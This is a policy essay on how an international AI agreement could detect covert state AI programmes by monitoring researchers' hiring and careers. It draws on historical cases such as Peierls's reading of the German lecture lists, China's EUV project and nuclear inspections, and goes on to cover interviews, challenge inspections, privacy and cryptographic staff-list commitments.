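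Careless staff may be easier to find now that people put their careers online. Gizmodo's *Job Networking Site LinkedIn Filled With Secret NSA Program Names* (2013) describes how Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union searched LinkedIn for the names of secret US surveillance programmes that the Washington Post had just revealed. He found profiles that mentioned them alongside other code names, and one analyst had listed more than two dozen programmes. However, Soghoian knew what to search for only because the names had already been published. The profiles had not exposed the programmes on their own, although anyone could read them.

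### What a Soviet physicist noticed in the journals

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research after Germany invaded in 1941, and Flyorov tried to persuade colleagues and officials to resume it. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans were working in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

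The physicist Rudolf Peierls told the story this way in The New York Review of Books in 1995, when he reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says more broadly that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. Peierls's narrower version is safer to rely on. The library's account also mistakenly says that Flyorov read *Physical Review Letters*, which was not founded until 1958.

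Flyorov's letter came 39 months before the first atomic test and four months before the US Army formally set up the Manhattan Project. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding their papers in 1940, before the project existed. The missing papers were a far better early warning than anything reporters learned about xAI or Meta.

But Flyorov's reasoning was less reliable than the outcome suggests. Soviet nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing in 1941, because most of them had moved to other war work. An American who noticed this and reasoned as Flyorov did would have wrongly concluded that Stalin was building a bomb. AI researchers today have at least as many innocent reasons not to publish.

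It isn't clear that the letter changed Stalin's mind, either. Soviet intelligence had obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a project later in 1942 but did not make it a crash programme until after Hiroshima. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the material from Britain was disinformation. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), also drawing on Holloway, describes Soviet leaders as well informed about the Manhattan Project but in no hurry, even as the Americans prepared their first test.

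Inspectors could easily have the same problem, because evidence of a hidden programme is useless if governments don't believe it. Flyorov's observation did not depend on the spies, so it could have made their reports more credible. But Soviet officials consulted scientists in 1942 without telling them about the intelligence, so those scientists could not compare it with Flyorov's observation.

### Peierls and the lecture lists

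Peierls had used a similar method himself. He was a German-born physicist who had moved to Britain and co-wrote the 1940 memorandum that first showed how a uranium bomb could work. Early in the war, British intelligence asked him through an intermediary how to find out what German scientists were doing in this field. He recalled his answer in an interview recorded for the American Institute of Physics (*Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*).

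Peierls suggested tracking the people most likely to take part, and checking whether they were away from their universities or had many visitors. His list of names began with Werner Heisenberg. Intelligence officers replied that this was peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving the country. Peierls was horrified and decided to do his own research.

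Each semester, a German physics journal listed the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the lists could not be faked, because people nearby would notice if a professor was not giving the lectures under his name. The lists showed nearly all German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. British or American lists would have looked very different, because so many physicists there had left for war work.

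Heisenberg, one of the exceptions, was not lecturing. A student in Leipzig, where he taught, had thanked a different professor for help with a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls also found that Karl Wirtz was among those writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for another journal. Peierls concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program."

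Peierls was largely right, though he admitted that he had not identified everyone involved. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2014) that Heisenberg and Wirtz both worked on reactors and isotope separation at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, which the German army had taken over at the start of the war. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that historians generally accept Walker's view of the project's size. Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, because its officials and scientists thought nobody could build a bomb in time for a war they expected to win quickly.

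Yet the lecture lists could not have ruled out a German project. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how the army began assigning leading physicists to uranium research in September 1939. Heisenberg was at first only an adviser to the Berlin institute, and other professors could do research for the army and still teach. The lists showed how many physicists had left their usual work, but this reliably indicated the project's size only if a large project would have needed them full time. That was a reasonable assumption, since it was true in Britain and America.

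Peierls also told the story long afterwards, when he knew how it ended. People are more likely to retell correct guesses than wrong ones, and nobody has counted the wartime inferences of this kind that failed. The Allies did not treat the matter as settled. As their armies advanced into Germany, they sent a mission called Alsos to find and question the nuclear scientists.

His evidence was unusually good because he knew what a normal semester looked like and because other people would have noticed a false entry. LinkedIn profiles lack the second advantage, since they can go out of date unnoticed, but university timetables might still have it for academics who teach.

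### China's secret lithography machine

China's attempt to build an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the closest recent parallel to a covert AI programme, because it depended on experienced recruits. ASML, the Dutch maker of these chip-printing machines, has never sold one to a customer in China, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block such sales.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype chipmaking machine (Daily Sabah, *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and that this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. The prototype was complete by early 2025. It could produce the right kind of light but had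 not yet made a working chip. The government wanted one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts working abroad. Recruits received signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Two ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei, which coordinates much of the project, had been approaching people like them since at least 2020. The team included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML.

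Recruits to the project used false names, and managers kept teams apart so that few people understood the whole. One veteran engineer arrived to find he already knew some of his new colleagues from ASML. Thousands of engineers across the country worked on the wider effort, but most would have known only a small part of the secret.

Outsiders could still see much of the recruitment. The bonuses appeared in government policy documents, and in March 2025 a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, went to another state institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An analyst could have concluded from this evidence that China was trying to build an EUV machine, but that would have been unsurprising because China had openly made self-sufficiency in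 chips a national goal. The hiring gave little indication of how far the work had progressed, which was the part China kept secret.

Even ASML, which had employed the engineers, seems to have been unaware of the prototype. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may have known more than he said, and he may still be right about a machine that can make chips commercially. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees, and an employer has no reason to ask where a retired employee has gone. A list of former ASML staff would also have missed the roughly 100 recent graduates who worked on copying components.

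The secret came out because insiders spoke anonymously to Reuters. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei responded to Reuters' questions. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) repeated the findings and quoted a China specialist who suspected a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, but that reaction does not confirm the report. The broad account is plausible because several people described the project, and patents and policy documents support parts of it. The claim that the work would have failed without ASML's veterans is weaker, because it comes from people close to the project and outsiders cannot test it.

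### Raids on recruiters in Taiwan

Taiwan's government has more experience than any other in investigating the secret recruitment of chip engineers. Chinese companies need official approval to recruit there, and in 2020 the Investigation Bureau, Taiwan's main counter-espionage agency, created a task force to deal with companies that recruit without it. The task force had investigated more than 100 cases by March 2025, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* (SMIC is China's largest chipmaker).

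The bureau carries out many of its raids in large sweeps, and the recent ones have grown.

| Sweep | Chinese companies under investigation | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 | 30 | 65 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July and August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The 2024 numbers come from the Taipei Times (2024), and those for March 2026 come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Taiwan Probes 11 Chinese Firms for Illegal Poaching of Tech Talent* (2026). The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* covers the latest sweep. The bureau questioned about eight people per company in each of the first three sweeps and about seven in the fourth. The number of people questioned therefore grew because the bureau investigated more companies, which it could have done without any increase in illegal recruitment.

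The investigations are also based only on suspicion, though some lead to prosecutions. On 1 October 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted a man for allegedly running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip company and asked for an 18-month prison sentence (Focus Taiwan, *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm*, 2026). The number of companies and searches does not show how many engineers moved, or how long the recruiters had worked before anyone noticed.

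An official told the Taipei Times (2022) that the known cases were "the tip of the iceberg", and the bureau said this was its own view. An agency that fights poaching has an obvious reason to emphasise how common it is. The official could well be right, though, because the suspects often posed as Taiwanese or non-Chinese foreign companies.

Hidden ownership is a serious problem for anyone who relies on professional profiles. Suppose ten engineers leave a leading company in Taiwan for an unfamiliar local start-up. A count of job changes would show the surge, but even accurate profiles would not reveal that the start-up belonged to a Chinese company. Taiwan's investigators can find out by searching offices and questioning staff. The American or British authorities could do the same if a foreign government secretly recruited AI researchers in San Francisco or London, and they would have a strong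 interest in doing so. An international inspectorate would need those authorities' help. Such investigations would not work against a government that recruited only at home.

### Programmes that inspectors missed

All of these cases eventually came to light, which makes them a misleading sample. Suppose ten governments run secret programmes, and outsiders discover four after three years each but never learn about the other six. Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that secrecy lasts three years.

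Nuclear inspections show how often a serious search for secret work has failed. Baker (2023) reviewed their record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, inspectors mostly check the nuclear material that a state has declared. Inspections under these agreements missed secret facilities built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, secret research in Yugoslavia, and foreign purchases by South Korea.

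Iraq came close to a bomb despite regular inspections, and its programme became fully known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded by creating the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors much wider access at 24 hours' notice. Signing it is voluntary, so states could still hide facilities, as Libya and Syria did into the 2000s.

Baker finds no known major failure in states that have adopted the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Iran is the only such state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol applied. The IAEA did detect undeclared activities there, though it could not establish the details. It is also slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states (45%) with both a comprehensive safeguards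 agreement and the Additional Protocol.

More hopefully, none of the programmes that inspectors missed produced a weapon before it was discovered or abandoned. Much of the credit belongs to national intelligence agencies, whose tips Baker thinks appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* similarly concludes that the surest way to find hidden warheads is through someone who knows where they are. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, or a small AI cluster, with little outside for a satellite to detect.

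South Africa completed six nuclear bombs during the 1980s, before it joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It began dismantling them in July 1990 and admitted having built them only in March 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme since 1977, when Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the programme continued.

After the announcement, South Africa gave the IAEA its production records and a list of the people who had worked on the programme, and let inspectors interview former staff. Inspectors accounted for the highly enriched uranium to within about 5%. Information about staff can evidently be very useful once a government cooperates. For example, it would help to check whether a state had closed an AI programme, even if the same information had not exposed the programme.

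### Travel restrictions on Chinese AI researchers

China has limited the travel of some of its AI researchers, but this is not necessarily a sign of secret work. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading researchers to avoid the United States. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

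Both cases have obvious explanations other than a covert programme. DeepSeek had become famous two months before the report, so foreign recruiters wanted its staff and rivals wanted to learn what they knew. The Manus restriction concerned the sale of a company.

Restrictions on one small group could still draw attention to it. If twenty specialists in the same field suddenly stopped attending foreign conferences while their colleagues kept going, other researchers would notice, much as Peierls noticed Heisenberg. If all leading researchers had to stay at home, those in a secret programme would look like the rest. The German lecture lists were useful to Peierls because most physicists were in their usual places, and he would have learned very little if Germany had stopped publishing the lists.

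A general ban would also make other evidence harder to get, because researchers who cannot leave have fewer chances to talk privately to foreigners or to defect. The Chinese restrictions reported so far would therefore probably help to hide a programme, even if that is not their purpose, but they are very weak evidence that one exists.

### How long the secrets lasted, and what would differ for AI

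| Programme | Who did not know, and for how long | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The American public, for three years; Soviet leaders, hardly at all | Spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |
| German uranium project | Britain suspected it early, but the Allies confirmed its size only near the end of the war | Public records gave hints; captured scientists and documents settled it |
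| Iraq's nuclear programme | IAEA inspectors, through the 1980s | Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed |
| South Africa's bombs | The public, from the 1980s until 1993 | The government's own announcement |
| China's EUV machine | The public, for about six years after the recruitment drive began and less than one after the prototype was complete | Insiders who talked to Reuters |
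| Recruiters in Taiwan | Unknown | Raids and questioning |

The movement or silence of experts gave useful hints about the American and German projects, but did not settle the matter in any of these cases. People with direct knowledge, such as spies, captured scientists or anonymous sources, settled it more often. This would help a covert AI programme stay hidden, because far fewer people would have direct knowledge of it than had of the Manhattan Project.

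A simple model shows how much the number matters. Suppose each insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the programme in any year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* insiders keep the secret for *t* years is then:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>

If *p* is one in 1,000 (an invented figure), a programme with 3,000 insiders has only about a 0.2% chance of staying secret for two years. With 300 insiders the chance is about 55%, and with 50 it is 90%. The model treats insiders as independent, but in reality one unhappy team might produce several informants and a loyal one none. Even so, automation would greatly help a government that wanted to cheat. In this model, replacing 250 of 300 people with AI would cut the risk of exposure from 45% to 10%.

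Secrecy would be harder for an AI programme in some ways. The Manhattan Project hid factories the size of towns, which modern satellites would reveal, and a very large data centre would be almost as conspicuous. Frontier AI researchers also tend to come from a few companies in a few cities, where they know one another and move often. Former colleagues might notice an unexplained absence sooner than ASML noticed what its retired engineers were doing. An agreement could also give them a reason to report it, whereas the engineers' former colleagues at ASML had no inspectorate to tell.

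The larger worry is that an AI programme could succeed faster than these earlier programmes did. The Manhattan Project took about three years to test a bomb, and China's engineers took roughly five or six to complete their EUV prototype. With enough chips, xAI built a competitive model in two years and Meta's new team did so in ten months. An AI programme that stayed hidden for half as long as the EUV project could train a competitive model, and probably its successor, in that time.

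## How could an international agreement use evidence about hiring?

Few published proposals for verifying an AI agreement would have inspectors track researchers' careers, and those that do give little detail. Together, though, the proposals describe most of what inspectors could do after noticing a hiring surge. They could check staff lists, question the government, interview the recruits and, if they were still suspicious, visit the site.

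### Proposals that involve people

Scher and Thiergart (2024) briefly discuss the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of verification methods, under the entry "tracking of relevant personnel". They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggest that "various measures" could confirm that these people are not working on covert national projects, but they don't specify the measures. They are more definite about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they think governments could set up within a year if as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

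The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further because it restricts research as well as large training runs. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under Article IX, each state would create an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explain the restrictions to them, and penalise anyone who violated the restrictions. The treaty's technical body could arrange interviews with people who had once done restricted research, monitor their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations.

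Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring employment. Governments set up the centre in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. It offered them money and foreign contacts, which encouraged them to tell it what they were doing. AI researchers who expected only questions and penalties would have reason to withhold that information.

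Scher's later paper lists 28 mechanisms, eight of which address covert projects. Among those eight, he gives priority to whistleblowers, followed by intelligence on organisations and people already known to be high-risk. In discussing this group, he mentions hiring as one of the things that financial intelligence might detect.

Baker and colleagues focus more on what people know than on where they work. The whistleblower programmes and interviews they propose rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. Frontier models have involved large groups. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods would work when the stakes are high, because a government could choose only loyal people for a violation and keep inspectors away from witnesses.

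### Why do so few proposals cover employment?

Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment. Three use none of the methods that depend on people: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Strict limit on training compute (operations) | Whistleblower protection | Interviews or human intelligence | Monitoring of employment |
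|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | No | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | No | No | No |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | No | No | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | Left open | Yes | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Left open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Left open | Yes | Yes | No |
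| Scher and Thiergart | Left open | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This is probably in large part because Koopmanschap and Barten studied agreements that rely on controlling hardware. If an agreement limits only chips and training runs, inspectors have no direct reason to track researchers. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that may need only a few chips, so they have to pay attention to people.

Even the count of two overstates the support. Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred measures, so a short entry on personnel is hardly a recommendation. Both works also come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they are weak evidence of wider support.

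Baker and colleagues give a practical reason to concentrate on chips. They compare the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how large a physical footprint they have. High-end chips are highly specialised and have a large footprint, whereas researchers are only somewhat specialised and have a medium one. An inspector monitoring AI chips sees mostly AI work, but one monitoring people also learns a good deal unrelated to the agreement.

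Harack and colleagues most clearly reject monitoring people, which they expect to create strategic as well as practical problems. Scher is one of the paper's many co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. A government may have military reasons to hide where its experts work. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. A state that refused to account for its AI researchers might likewise be hiding something other than a forbidden AI project, and inspectors would struggle to tell the difference.

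### From an alert to an inspection

Suppose that a year after an agreement takes effect, a robotics company hires 15 former frontier researchers in three months. The draft treaty permits work on robots for specific tasks, so the company may well be innocent. In the earlier example, a surge alone implied only about a 4% chance of a prohibited project under present conditions, though the chance could be much higher under a well-enforced ban. It makes sense to start with simple checks and use intrusive ones only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

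| Step | In the draft AI treaty | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Check staff lists | The technical body may monitor the employment of former researchers | Chemical Weapons Convention: states declare relevant activities and open facility records |
| Question the state | It must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within 5 days | Chemical Weapons Convention: an answer within 10 days |
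| Interview people | The United States and China conduct interviews, and the home state may observe | Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention: inspectors may interview staff |
| Inspect the site | Access within 24 hours, if the executive council agrees by consensus | Chemical Weapons Convention: short-notice inspections, which no state has ever requested |

**Staff lists.** Inspectors would first check whether the company had declared its new recruits. Baker and colleagues describe a programme in which inspectors regularly meet relevant employees in person, giving each a safe chance to report a violation. A state could cheat by leaving people out or sending impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared staff with publication records and social media, testing whether people know what their jobs require, and checking whether the number of staff is plausible.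 Hiring data would be well suited to the modest task of checking the list. In the example, inspectors might find that 12 of the 15 recruits are on the company's list, in jobs that fit its business, and that three are missing.

Inspectors would then ask the government about the three people who are unaccounted for. Perhaps they work for a subsidiary, or left after a month. The government's answer would probably resolve most alerts. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle such ambiguities, as some arms control agreements have had, because routine questions cause less offence than accusations.

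Asking a government about its hiring would also warn it if it were guilty. Under the draft treaty, the government would have five days to explain and, if the council then ordered an inspection, another day to open the site. A hidden site with 5,000 H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's strict limit in a little over two days, so it could finish a prohibited training run before inspectors arrived. If inspectors also had good evidence of hidden chips, they should request an inspection immediately instead of asking first.

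**Interviews.** Interviews are a natural way to follow up a hiring alert. A government can move chips in six days, but the people who used them will still remember what they did. Hiring data can also help to decide whom to interview.

In another invented example, a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff has secretly lent 20 of them to a state programme, and each of the 20 has a one-in-ten chance of giving it away in an interview. If inspectors interview 50 employees at random, they will reach one of the 20 on average, and the chance of exposing the programme is about 10%. Now suppose that unexplained absences and odd job changes lead inspectors to 50 people who include all 20. The chance of exposure becomes:

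1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Coaching would lower both figures, and insiders who had rehearsed the same story would not be independent. But choosing the right people would still give a large advantage.

Scher and Thiergart want interviews with researchers to take place on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's own government observe, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would report their government in front of its representative. Baker and colleagues would restrict questions to a narrow, agreed list so that interviewers could not seek other secrets.

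A reliable lie detector would probably help verification more than any amount of hiring data, but it would also be very useful to a secret police force. Scher would fund research into better lie detectors and use them as an extra layer of screening, since even a weak signal might justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could so easily abuse them.

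Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but made them easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection that one state requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft treaty would require its whole council to approve an inspection. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft treaty would require faster access than the convention, which gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

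Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks after Syria joined the convention in 2013, but other governments relied on special missions instead of requesting a challenge inspection. States are therefore unlikely to request one because a company hired 15 people.

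Nuclear inspectors have used a similar power, with mixed results. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments still learned a good deal from the refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

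They also describe measures that go further than asking a question but stop short of a full inspection. Inspectors could interview more of a suspected organisation's staff, examine more of its computing records, or, in an emergency, demand that it switch off some chips while they investigate. For the robotics company, a closer look at its declared chips would probably settle the matter faster than a surprise visit.

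Mistakes would be dangerous under the draft treaty, which permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes where there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence. A hiring surge should never count as such evidence, even if the state refuses to explain it.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher's paper considers three kinds of violator: covert state programmes, established organisations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and independent researchers with few resources. The procedure would work very differently for each.

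A state with a covert programme writes its own staff lists and answers the inspectors' questions, and if it is the United States or China it can veto the inspection. Inspectors could make lying harder by, for example, giving the government a list of 300 experts and asking to meet any 30 of them at their usual workplaces, at a day's notice. If 50 of the 300 had joined a covert programme, a random 30 would include five of them on average. The government would have to bring those five back, with a convincing account of their recent work, every time inspectors asked. These meetings would not reveal a team of new graduates whose names were never on the list.

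Some specialties have so few experts that inspectors could contact nearly all of them. For example, a secret project might need experts in hardware security to defeat monitoring devices on chips. One such expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, counting graduate students, and that the best groups know one another. Telling each of them how to report an approach from a secret project would be inexpensive. Financial rewards could encourage them to report. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

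Hiring evidence could also help intelligence agencies report covert programmes. Harack and colleagues point out that an agency may be unwilling to reveal a violation because the evidence would expose a spy or a technical method. Evidence from public records carries no such risk. An agency that had learned of a secret laboratory from an informant could direct inspectors to the unexplained disappearance of twelve researchers without mentioning the informant. Other governments could then check this evidence themselves.

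At a known laboratory, inspectors would have much better evidence than public hiring data. Scher suggests full-time auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Companies already use door-entry logs and network activity to catch staff who are secretly working a second job, and inspectors could use the same records to find staff on loan to a state programme. If hiring surged at such a laboratory, inspectors would mostly just ask the resident auditor about it. Departures would deserve more attention, because the auditor might not know where the people had gone.

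Independent researchers are unlikely to cause a hiring surge. Scher expects them to make slow progress, unless they find a new approach to AI that needs little hardware. Some might publish their results or organise events out of conviction, which would be easier to notice than a few people changing jobs. Employment records might be more useful for helping these researchers than for catching them. A ban would put many researchers out of work, and the national agencies in the draft treaty could use the records to find them and offer grants for permitted research, much as the International Science and Technology Center did for nuclear scientists.

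### Privacy, nationality and the freedom to change jobs

Monitoring careers would mean keeping files on thousands of people, nearly all of them innocent. European data protection law applies even to personal information posted publicly online. Whoever collects it needs a lawful reason and normally has to tell the people concerned. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined Kaspr, a company that gathered contact details from LinkedIn, €240,000, partly because it had collected details that users had chosen to hide. China's privacy law forbids organisations from giving personal information stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

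Governments could make the monitoring lawful by ratifying a treaty and passing matching laws, but that would not make it proportionate. The case for monitoring is strongest if inspectors record only a name, an employer and two dates for each of a few thousand people with frontier experience. It is much weaker if they include the tens of thousands who might contribute, or collect data on travel, finances and private messages. For sensitive AI data, Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods and storage in the owner's country. Both would suit employment records, although a short storage period would make it harder to notice someone who disappeared gradually.

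Nationality is a more serious problem, because analysts looking for another country's secret programme will be tempted to suspect people who were born there. From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the department ended the initiative, it acknowledged a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently.

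Nationality would also be weak evidence that a researcher belongs to a secret programme. Suppose that half of all frontier researchers come from a certain country, and that everyone in that country's secret programme does too. Members of the programme are then only twice as likely as other researchers to come from the country, so knowing someone's nationality can at most double the odds that they are a member. A 4% probability would rise to about 8%, and half the profession would come under suspicion. Some of those people might respond by moving back to the country, which would give its programme more experts to recruit.

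Inspectors could reduce the problem by leaving nationality out of the score and regularly checking whether alerts affected some groups more than others. The results would still not be neutral, because someone who returns home to look after a parent and stops updating their profile looks much like a recruit to a secret programme, and immigrants are more likely to have parents abroad.

Monitoring might also discourage people from changing jobs. If hiring five people from the same laboratory brought a visit from inspectors, some employers would hire only four, or avoid that laboratory's staff altogether. Scher's list includes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. Researchers who knew about these operations would have good reason to distrust any discreet job offer, including real ones from start-ups that had not yet announced themselves.

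An agreement could soften these effects by letting people change jobs without asking permission and by directing questions to the employer instead of the recruit. A company planning to hire a large team could explain its plans to inspectors in advance so that the surge doesn't alarm them. Most of the restriction on careers would come from the ban on frontier research. People who think that ban is necessary to prevent a catastrophe may consider a few questions about a new job a minor burden, but opponents of the ban are unlikely to accept the monitoring.

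### Who would hold the records?

A complete register of frontier researchers would be valuable to spies and to companies trying to poach researchers. Harack and colleagues warn that states could also abuse challenge inspections by requesting access for unrelated reasons. Pretending to be worried about hiring would be an easy way to do this. Scher lists political repression among the risks if governments adopt his mechanisms without adequate safeguards.

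The large intelligence agencies of the United States and China may well have such lists already, since much of the information is public. This is less reassuring for researchers in smaller countries, and the staff lists and interview notes would still be new information.

| Design | Who would hold the information | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty's technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China | Two governments receive data on everyone |
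| Scher and Thiergart | Probably national intelligence agencies | Little outside control |
| Scher | Verification authorities, perhaps with staff from several states; financial intelligence stays with governments | Depends on how governments set up the authority |
| Baker and colleagues | Mostly the employer or its state; inspectors receive narrow answers | The state can falsify records |
| Harack and colleagues | No central register of people; inspectors concentrate on hardware | Small research teams may go unnoticed |

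Article IX of the draft treaty promises reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but Article X obliges the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering. Anything a researcher in Paris or Bangalore told inspectors in confidence would therefore reach both governments. Scher and colleagues' reason for this rule is that neither power would trust an agreement it could not verify for itself, and there would be no agreement without them. For employment records, though, it would be safer to pass on only the cases that inspectors could not explain.

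Cryptography offers another option. Harack and colleagues describe commitments, which let a state prove later that it has not altered a record, without showing the record now. For a staff list, this could work as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each researcher, with the person's name, employer and start date, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs each entry through a one-way function, which turns it into a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the entry, and the random number prevents outsiders from guessing names and testing them.
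3. It gives the codes to inspectors and keeps the entries.
4. If an alert later concerns one person, the state reveals that entry and its random number. Inspectors run the same function and check that the result matches a code they already hold.

Inspectors would therefore learn about one researcher instead of thousands, and the state could not invent an explanation after the alert. The state could still have lied from the start, so inspectors would need to meet a sample of the people on the list. Harack and colleagues do not apply the method to staff lists, and their doubts about monitoring people would remain.

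### What happens once people know about the monitoring

Public information may become unavailable when its owners learn how others use it. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to commercial databases, partly in response to reports by American think tanks, including CSET, that had drawn on public Chinese records. Companies can also cut off access. hiQ Labs used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn tried to block it in 2017 and, after five years in court, obtained a judgment that ended the practice.

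Managers of a covert programme could tell recruits to keep their profiles current but list a false employer, which would defeat both a count of arrivals and a search for people who had vanished. The draft treaty forbids deliberate concealment from other states' remote monitoring. Negotiators could extend that rule to false employment records, though someone would still have to discover that the records were false.

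Inspectors might protect the method by keeping their criteria secret, but then an innocent company could not easily find out why they suspected it. It would be better to rely on public data mainly at the beginning. Once an agreement was in force, inspectors would get most of their information from declared staff lists and meetings with the people on them, neither of which depends on what researchers choose to post. Public records would be most useful for establishing where people worked before the agreement, because analysts would still have their saved copies if the originals were deleted. However, analysts would have to start collecting profiles before a treaty authorised it and before any inspectorate was accountable for how the profiles were used.
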